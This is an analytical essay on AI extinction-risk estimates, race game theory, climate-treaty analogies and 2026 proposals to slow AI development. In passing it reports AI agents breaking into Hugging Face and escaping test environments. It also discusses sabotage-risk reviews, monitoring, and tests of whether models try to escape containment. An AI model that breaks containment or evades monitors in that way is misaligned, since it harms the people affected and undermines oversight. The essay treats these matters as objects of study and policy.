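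In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI specialists and superforecasters, people trained in predicting world events and with a strong record of doing so, spent months trying to persuade each other. Few changed their minds, despite prize money for successful persuasion. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent.

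*The Economics of p(doom)* reports a more recent figure from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. In March 2026, its users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
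| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% (mean) |

If a life is valued at $10 million, eliminating the 3 percent risk that specialists estimate is worth $300,000 to each person. Using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent lowers that value to $38,000, about one-eighth as much.

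Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50 percent, apparently with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures cannot be averaged, because they have different deadlines and conditions.

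The survey of 272 experts that Prideaux discussed used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, but it asked about the same risks with and without precautions. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. With practical precautions, only 5 stayed above 10 percent. A cost-benefit analyst needs this kind of comparison, although both sets of estimates here are opinions.

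### How wording and selection change the answers

In a slightly different question, Grace and colleagues asked another random group of researchers for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could have that effect, so the risk from it can't be higher than the risk from all of them combined. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The change of wording doubled the median, which would also double the value of removing the risk.

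Worried people may also be more likely to respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited, but he declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About one in seven of those invited took part. Nobody knows how the others would have answered, but if they had averaged 1 percent, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 3 percent instead of the respondents' 16 percent. Few respondents skipped the subject once they had started, since at least 95 percent answered some version of each type of extinction question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

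How respondents are selected can have a very large effect on their mean estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Before it began, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent on nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked.

An open-ended survey question gave a very different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named about three times as often. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The result is compatible with the earlier survey, because someone who thinks extinction has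 a 5 percent chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The response rate was 7.6 percent, lower than in the earlier survey.

AI experts also disagree about the odds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning about those ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models. Because the models were trained on human writing, their answers mostly reflect the human debate.

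### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to develop like a normal technology, think governments should ignore all these probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a reference class, meaning similar drivers. Superintelligence has no reference class because nothing in the past is similar enough to it. Theory can sometimes replace records. No asteroid impact has caused human extinction, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur by using physics and observations of thousands of small ones. The risk from AI depends on future technology and how people will govern it, and no tested theory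 predicts either.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record, which is very weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, the penalty is the square of the error. A forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance to something that doesn't happen loses only 0.0001 points, compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who is always right and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which was better. Superforecasters' success with elections and wars is therefore weak evidence that 0.38 percent is right, and AI specialists have no better record.

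The economist Tyler Cowen made a related complaint in 2023. He pointed out that climate researchers publish formal models that others can examine, and asked those who fear AI to do the same. Economists have since built models of AI catastrophe, but Jones's model takes the probability of catastrophe as an input. Chan and colleagues model how quickly AI might improve, but not whether people would lose control of it. So Cowen's request has not really been met, though a formal model would not help much without data to test it.

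Climate scientists can project warming with and without emissions cuts. As a reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI risk has no clear case without precautions to compare against, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. The reader overstates the problem in concluding that probabilities are useless here, but people who forecast an AI catastrophe should state which precautions they assume, and most do not.

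### If nobody knows the odds

Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, and that calling it minuscule needs as much support as calling it 25 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is itself a judgement about the odds, and it is hard to reconcile with their main argument.

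They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because a government should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. This is a good principle for judging a ban on publishing model weights. It is a much weaker objection to funding research or asking a company to test its containment, which limit freedom very little.

Both sides can be right, in which case the sensible policies are those that are worthwhile across most of the plausible range. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove a hundredth of whatever risk exists, and the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion. The programme is then worthwhile at any risk above 0.03 percent, so a typical superforecaster and a typical AI specialist should both support it. A $1 trillion programme that removed a fiftieth of the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1.5 percent,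 so only the specialist should support it. The fractions removed are also guesses, but the dispute over probabilities clearly matters much more for large programmes than for small ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One such policy is better containment of AI agents, which would have prevented the July 2026 break-ins. The reader who disagreed with them suggested that policies should also do well if the risk is high.

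### Testing the models that exist

Researchers can study present AI systems directly, without forecasting the whole century. In October 2025 Anthropic published its first report on whether its own models might act against people's wishes and help cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, so outside checks matter. METR has provided several, including a March 2026 review for which it saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

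In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. It gave much less credit to safeguards or to training the models to behave well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

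The review is better evidence than a survey, because the reviewers examined real systems and gave reasons that others can dispute. It is also reassuring about the risk in the summer of 2026. But a risk that is low because models lack ability will not stay low for long if their abilities keep growing at the pace METR has measured. The review therefore doesn't support a high or a minuscule estimate of the risk over the century.

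### The IPCC and its AI counterparts

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research. For the 2021 report, scientists drew on more than 14,000 publications, according to the IPCC. The scientists attach a defined level of confidence or probability to each main finding. Governments then approve the summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later.

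The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, leads about 100 experts who summarise research on general-purpose AI's abilities, risks and possible safeguards. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries support the work, but the experts control the text, so they can update it faster than the IPCC can. They describe the disagreement over loss of control but do not estimate how likely such a loss is.

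The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel is meant to summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year, without telling governments what to do. Its mandate excludes military uses, which are among the dangers that worry people most.

These panels can show governments where the evidence is strong, but they cannot replace missing evidence. A US panel estimated in 1979 that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it only in 2021, although scientists had known the physics and kept temperature records throughout. Waiting for a similar consensus on AI would probably take a long time too.

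### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

A follow-up study to the forecasting tournament found that many of the disagreements about AI came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. A single piece of news is therefore unlikely to bring the two sides together, even if they agree on what it means. Suppose both groups think an event is five times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one. If it happens, the superforecasters' estimate should rise from 0.38 to 1.9 percent and the specialists' from 3 to 13 percent, widening the gap in percentage points. Equally strong reassuring evidence would lower the original estimates to 0.08 and 0.6 percent.

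Some tests could provide strong evidence about the odds. Researchers could give models the ability and opportunity to escape a sealed system and see whether they try. They could also plant hidden faults in a model's behaviour and measure how often a company's monitors catch them. People who fear AI would have a reason to lower their estimates if safeguards kept working as models became more capable, and sceptics would have a reason to raise theirs if monitors missed more faults with each new model.

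Forecasters could also make more predictions about specific precautions with set deadlines, such as how many AI agents will escape their test environments next year with and without a certain containment rule. After a few years, their track records would show who understands how AI systems fail, though this would still be only indirect evidence about extinction. Economists estimating climate damage could agree on a method before seeing the results, then test it on data they have not used.

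METR's next reviews may be the most informative evidence available soon. If METR concludes that models could cause a catastrophe but tested safeguards would stop them, that would be a much stronger reason for confidence than the one it gave in October.

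## Free riding among states and companies

Governments could agree on the odds of a disaster and that prevention was worthwhile, and still do very little. Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, blames free riding for inaction on both climate change and AI risk. If this is right, better cost-benefit analysis won't change much, because the inaction doesn't come from miscalculation.

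### What one state gains by paying

Suppose each of ten equal states can buy one unit of prevention. Each unit costs its buyer 1 and gives every state, including the buyer, a benefit of 0.3. The total benefit to the group is therefore 3, but the buyer receives only 0.3 of it.

| Other states that pay | Result for a state that pays | Result for a state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
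| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Paying leaves a state 0.7 worse off, whatever the others do. If every state therefore refuses to pay, each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if all had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A small treaty can still survive. If four states agree to contribute, each gains 0.2. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing. Each member therefore does better by staying. A treaty of five is less stable, because a state that leaves still gets 1.2 from the remaining four, compared with 0.5 as a member. So four states contribute, six ride free, and the world gains 8 out of a possible 20.

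States that face the same choice every year could deter free riding by threatening to stop paying, but the threat is hard to believe. Suppose all ten states pay every year and threaten to stop for good as soon as one cheats. A state that cheats gains 0.7 once and then loses 2 a year, so cheating is worthwhile only for a government that values next year's benefits at less than about a quarter of this year's. But after one state cheats, the other nine still gain 1.7 each by continuing to pay, and they would have to give that up to punish it.

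### When the racer shares the catastrophe

In the ten-state game, a state that pays loses only its money, while an AI developer that holds back may also let a rival take the lead. But a developer that races and causes a catastrophe suffers it along with everyone else.

Take two developers, A and B. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, they get 1 each. Now add a chance that racing by either one causes a catastrophe that costs each of them 10. If that chance is 5 percent, the average results are as follows, with A's first:

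| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −0.5, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. At a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, the incentives change:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now neither developer wants to race against a rival that holds back. But each still prefers racing to being left behind, so both may race because they don't trust each other. Economists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. At 30 percent, holding back is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

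With these payoffs, the change comes at a risk of 20 percent. If each developer would lose 100 instead of 10 in a catastrophe, the change comes at 2 percent. The relevant risk is how much each developer believes racing adds to the chance of catastrophe. With the 20 percent threshold, if A believes this added risk is 30 percent and B believes it is 5 percent, B will race, and A will race too because it expects B to. Agreement among worried developers therefore achieves little if one capable rival isn't worried. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may even believe that its participation makes a catastrophe less likely, in which case a high risk is a reason to stay in the race.

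### Is AI a single round?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog essay, argues that the AI race will remain a prisoner's dilemma. Climate negotiators meet repeatedly, and growing damage gradually makes cooperation look worthwhile. In the AI race, the essay suggests, the first developer to build AGI might win permanently, with no visible damage beforehand to warn the others. The essay acknowledges that the dilemma would weaken if competitors came to believe they would lose control of what they build.

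Events in 2026 count against the claim that there would be no warning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several warnings. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. That pause also shows that a leading developer can stop briefly on its own.

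There have also been many rounds so far, as developers release new models every few months and watch what their rivals do. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. In the 5 percent example above, two developers can sustain restraint by each promising to hold back for as long as the other does, provided they think the chance of another round is above about 38 percent. But nobody may recognise the last round in advance, and a developer that expects it soon has less reason to keep its promise.

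The essay is also too hopeful about climate change. Visible damage gives people a reason to cooperate, but each country still has a reason to leave the effort to others. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, points out that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced nothing like a proportionate response. The campaigner expects the Hugging Face break-in to fade in the same way unless a public movement keeps up pressure.

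### Experiments with a catastrophe

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether fear of a catastrophe can stop people free riding. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to buy poker chips for a shared pot. A student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The students could propose a group target and pledge a number of chips beforehand, but neither was binding.

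When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. The other twenty groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. The catastrophe was certain in sixteen of them and at least 80 percent likely in the other four.

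At these prices, if the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 15 chips each, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each student, or 20 cents with the ordinary payment. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €2 to the group, but only 20 cents of that goes to the buyer. Uncertainty about the threshold thus turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma much like the one among the ten states.

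In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg reported results for narrower ranges. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than about 16 chips, because an expensive chip would then be worth less to its buyer than it cost.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
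|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The theory correctly predicted where cooperation would break down, which is impressive for an experiment with students. But the students played for small sums, had equal resources, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments have longer relationships and can impose penalties. The experiments are strong evidence that fear alone is not enough to make people cooperate when they don't know where the danger starts, but weaker evidence about what governments will do.

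Climate change resembles the uncertain case. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research that puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the air already contains more than 420. In the groups that faced the widest range, the students proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Governments have likewise set a temperature goal, pledged less than it requires, and fallen behind on many of the pledges.

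AI resembles the uncertain case even more closely. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, and researchers don't agree on how to measure how close current systems are. In a November letter to the British prime minister, the UK's AI Security Institute called it "highly uncertain" how far AI will speed up its own development (quoted by the prime minister in an exchange published in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha 2026) applies the threshold experiments to AI companies, but it goes too far in saying that uncertainty about the consequences also destroys cooperation, since Barrett and Dannenberg found that it didn't. Disagreement over whether an AI disaster would kill a million people or everyone may therefore matter less to an agreement than disagreement over where the danger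 begins.

Governments could agree on a line, such as a score on a test, but it would not have the same effect as a known natural threshold. In the experiment, a group that stopped one chip short lost everything, so each student had a clear reason to buy their last chip. A company that slightly exceeds an agreed score may suffer no harm, so governments would need to attach a penalty to exceeding it. The 1.5 °C target had the same weakness. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that campaigners came to treat it as a cliff edge, although the science had never shown one there, and had to explain in 2024 that passing it did not mean all was lost.

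### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto didn't

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade restrictions to discourage free riding. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, once the loss of trade is larger than the gain from free riding, every country wants to join as long as it expects the others to. Every UN member has now ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls.

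Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than climate change. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were being developed. An American government analysis found that the cuts would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the ten-state game, this is like a buyer gaining more than 1 from each unit it buys. The United States, the largest producer, therefore had a reason to start without the trade restrictions, although they were important for bringing in reluctant countries.

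The Kyoto Protocol, adopted ten years later, lacked both advantages. Cutting emissions meant changing how whole economies got their energy. The United States never ratified the treaty, and it set no limit on China's emissions. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. It could avoid this penalty by leaving, and Canada left in 2011. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 40 percent between 1997 and 2012.

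In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments gave up on imposing targets and let each country write its own pledge, with no penalty for missing it. These terms brought in almost every country, including China and India, but President Trump has twice withdrawn the United States, with few repercussions for the country. As Juvshik points out, the UN cannot enforce the agreement. Still, countries had been unwilling to sign anything much stricter, and public pledges at least let each government see what the others were doing.

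In 2015, Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would all adopt a minimum carbon price and penalize non-members with a small tariff on all imports from them. In his model, the only agreements that last without penalties require very small emissions cuts. With tariffs of a few percent, most regions join and make substantial cuts, although the club gets harder to hold together as the carbon price rises.

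In the ten-state game, suppose each club member's tariff costs an outsider 0.1. Once eight states have joined, the other two would each lose 0.8 by staying out and only 0.7 by paying, so they join. With five members, an outsider loses only 0.5 and stays out. So the club needs a large group of founders who trust each other. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement. It is milder than Nordhaus's tariff because it covers only some goods and depends on the emissions from making them.

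An AI club could penalize nonmembers by denying them access to advanced chips. But the United States has restricted China's access since 2022, largely to stay ahead. The threat has less force against a country that already suffers much of the penalty, though an offer to lift the restrictions might be attractive. Barrett and Dannenberg describe another approach, in which countries agree on a technical standard that becomes more useful as more of them adopt it. The MARPOL treaty used such a standard to reduce oil releases from tankers. If banks and hospitals worldwide bought only AI systems that had passed a common safety test, developers would have a reason to have their systems tested even without a treaty.

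### Climate COPs and AI summits

Countries have met at UN climate conferences, known as COPs, almost every year since 1995. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) draws two lessons from them for AI. Governments agreed at the first conference, in Berlin, to negotiate binding limits before scientists had reached a strong consensus, so uncertainty is no excuse for refusing to start. But the Paris Agreement came only at the 21st conference, and AI may not allow that much time.

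The AI summits have so far moved away from binding rules. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. In Seoul the next year, companies made voluntary safety commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a weak declaration, and Perlo found the mood distinctly hostile to regulation. India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

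Perlo wants governments to draft an enforceable agreement before they need one, which seems wise. The AI summits are still young, but the climate conferences produced the Kyoto Protocol in about the same time. But Kyoto also showed that a binding treaty achieves little if the largest players stay out. For AI, an agreement between the United States and China would probably matter more than a declaration signed by a hundred other countries.

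*Notes from the other existential risk* gives a reason not to rule out China's cooperation on AI safety. China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined, though climate campaigners long saw it as obstructive for refusing binding targets. It is still the largest emitter, and it built its solar industry largely for its own economic benefit. AI safety has no obvious product that would be similarly profitable, so the example gives only modest hope.

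### Denial and warning

Fossil-fuel companies protected their business mostly by casting doubt on the danger. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group whose members included oil, coal and car companies, told American politicians in the 1990s that the science was too uncertain to justify limits on emissions, and campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol. Its scientific advisers had told it in 1995 that the basis of the greenhouse effect could not be denied.

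The heads of the leading AI companies warn the public about their own products. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei asked for the government to have power to block dangerous models. The July letter on pacing AI, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It calls for the tools to slow down later if necessary, but not for a slowdown now.

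Critics have a less generous explanation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes Amodei's fears as a convenient way to crush competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the concern may be real but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The AI Daily Brief, in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), sees merit in the complaint that companies are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

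That complaint is weaker than it sounds, because in both of the race games above, a developer that feared a catastrophe would keep racing and ask for a rule that binds everyone. A developer that wanted to keep out competitors might make the same request, so the request alone can't show which motive a developer has. Better evidence of fear would be a company's support for rules that burden it more than its rivals, or expensive precautions that it takes alone.

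The AI industry's political spending supports both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In the 1990s, by contrast, the largest American oil companies lobbied on the same side. Still, an AI company can publicly warn of extinction while its executives fund campaigns against the politicians most likely to act on that warning.

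### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf. Amodei wanted the US government to waive antitrust law, which bans many agreements between competitors, so that companies could coordinate. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

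Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The case is difficult because competitors that all cut back may be preventing a catastrophe or raising prices, and customers get less either way. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they accept that safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure. A sensible compromise would let companies discuss tests and safeguards but leave any limit on development to the government. The suit also discourages restraint, since a company that speaks openly about slowing down with its rivals now risks having its words used in court.

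On November 23, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word is the same as in a choice among eight equally likely words. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that companies would have to demonstrate their safeguards before each step up, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

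In effect, OpenAI is proposing an artificial threshold. It would give companies a shared numerical target, which they lack today. But two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do, because developers add many abilities through later training and tools. A company could therefore stay under the limit and keep competing to build more capable models. The proposal would also need a penalty for exceeding the limit. Without one, it resembles the pledges that most students broke in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with an uncertain threshold.

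In a follow-up published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. A visible first move can persuade a rival to hold back in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival takes the lead. Lifland's plan therefore depends on Chinese leaders also thinking the risk is high, or being persuaded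 that it is.

Also on November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a meeting of allies. But the plan so far has no limit on AI development and no penalty for countries that refuse to join, so it looks more like the Paris Agreement than the Montreal Protocol. Incident reporting may be its most useful part, since each country could then see some of what the others are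 doing.

These events support the view that incentives matter, but they don't show that incentives explain everything. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes a regulator partly because China "will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune (2026). But he also thinks that testing and approval would cause long delays, and that AI is too powerful to centralise. A treaty would address only the worry about China, and someone with the other two concerns might reject a regulator even if China accepted one.

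### What makes an AI agreement easier, and what makes it harder

Climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has only a handful of leading developers and, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, "a dozen or two states that matter". A small group can negotiate faster and detect cheating more easily. Its members still have an incentive to free ride, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people outside the group. The group may also grow. Axios reports that open-weight models are closing the gap with the leading American ones, and developers cannot recall these models once they are released.

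The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. No government ever had comparable control over coal. If the countries that host these companies agreed, they could track where large numbers of chips go and withhold them from developers that refuse inspection. These controls would work less well as developers learn to get the same results from fewer chips, and China is working hard to make its own chips.

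The speed of AI progress makes an agreement harder to reach. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force after governments signed it, while METR's measure of AI abilities has recently grown about tenfold each year. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies file plans in advance for specified emergencies and post bonds that they forfeit if they don't act. Knowing how others would respond should make it easier to trust them, although a company might forfeit its bond rather than fall behind its competitors.

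Military value is a more serious obstacle. A country that cuts emissions may lose some industry, but it doesn't usually fear that this will help a rival defeat it in war. Generals may, however, regard restraint on AI as disarmament. Countries have nevertheless limited nuclear weapons, which also have great military value. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that nuclear powers had little to gain from striking first because their rivals could retaliate, whereas a country that lost a race to superintelligence might have no such protection. This argument holds only if the winner gains a decisive advantage and keeps control of its system, and neither is certain.

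Arms control also depends on verification. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, and scientists can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and check them partly by satellite. A large AI data centre is easy to find because of its size and its city-scale power use, but inspectors can't tell from outside whether it is training a stronger model or answering customers' questions. They would need access to the chips or the records of what they ran, and governments and companies would worry about losing their secrets. To limit training by agreement, countries would therefore have to let outsiders into some of their most valuable buildings before they had much reason to trust each other.

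## What precaution money buys and who pays for it

An AI treaty would need inspectors, and somebody would have to pay them. Governments have decades of experience paying for climate precautions but very little paying for AI precautions.

### What people spend now

*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, Climate Policy Initiative, 2026) gives a preliminary estimate that people, companies and governments put about $2.06 trillion into dealing with climate change in 2025. In 2024, the last year with full data, about 95 percent of the money went to cutting emissions and only $64 billion went to adaptation, or coping with the warming that happens anyway.

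Governments paid $140 billion of the 2024 total from their own budgets. State-owned banks and companies put in roughly $600 billion, and commercial lenders, private companies and households supplied most of the rest. Households spent about $330 billion on things like electric cars and heat pumps.

These totals include the full price of each investment, not just the extra cost of making it clean. If a family buys a $40,000 electric car instead of a $35,000 petrol car, the whole $40,000 counts, even though the family paid only $5,000 extra, or nothing extra overall if it saves that much on fuel. As Second Thoughts points out, most climate money replaces money that people would have spent on fossil fuels and older equipment.

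Other totals cover different kinds of spending. *Global landscape of energy transition finance 2025* (IRENA and CPI, 2025) puts worldwide investment in the energy transition at $2.4 trillion in 2024. Rich countries provided or mobilised $136.7 billion for climate projects in developing countries that year, according to Nassar (*OECD*, 2026). That money is vulnerable, because total development aid fell by 23.3 percent in 2025, with the United States accounting for 70 percent of the drop (NRDC, *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand*, 2026). For the United States, Lashkari takes his range of 0.6–1.2 percent from a 2023 paper by Busch and Hsu. Taken as a share of GDP, that would be about $170–350 billion a year.

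The figures for AI safety spending are much less reliable. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million but gives no source. That figure is probably too low for today. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has a budget of about £66 million a year, and in October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to be split between health and "AI resilience", which includes safety. Frontier developers don't publish comparable figures for their own safety work.

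The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. That was about a fifth of what a national commission had recommended in 2021. Little of the money was for safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* reports that at the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, about 6 percent of AI money has gone to robustness (making systems work reliably in unfamiliar conditions) and 2 percent to interpretability (working out what happens inside them).

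| Spending | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Global climate finance, 2025 | $2.06 trillion | Full price of climate investments, public and private |
| US climate spending | $170–350 billion a year | Mitigation and prevention |
| Worldwide AI safety, 2024 | Just over $100 million | A rough estimate with no stated source |
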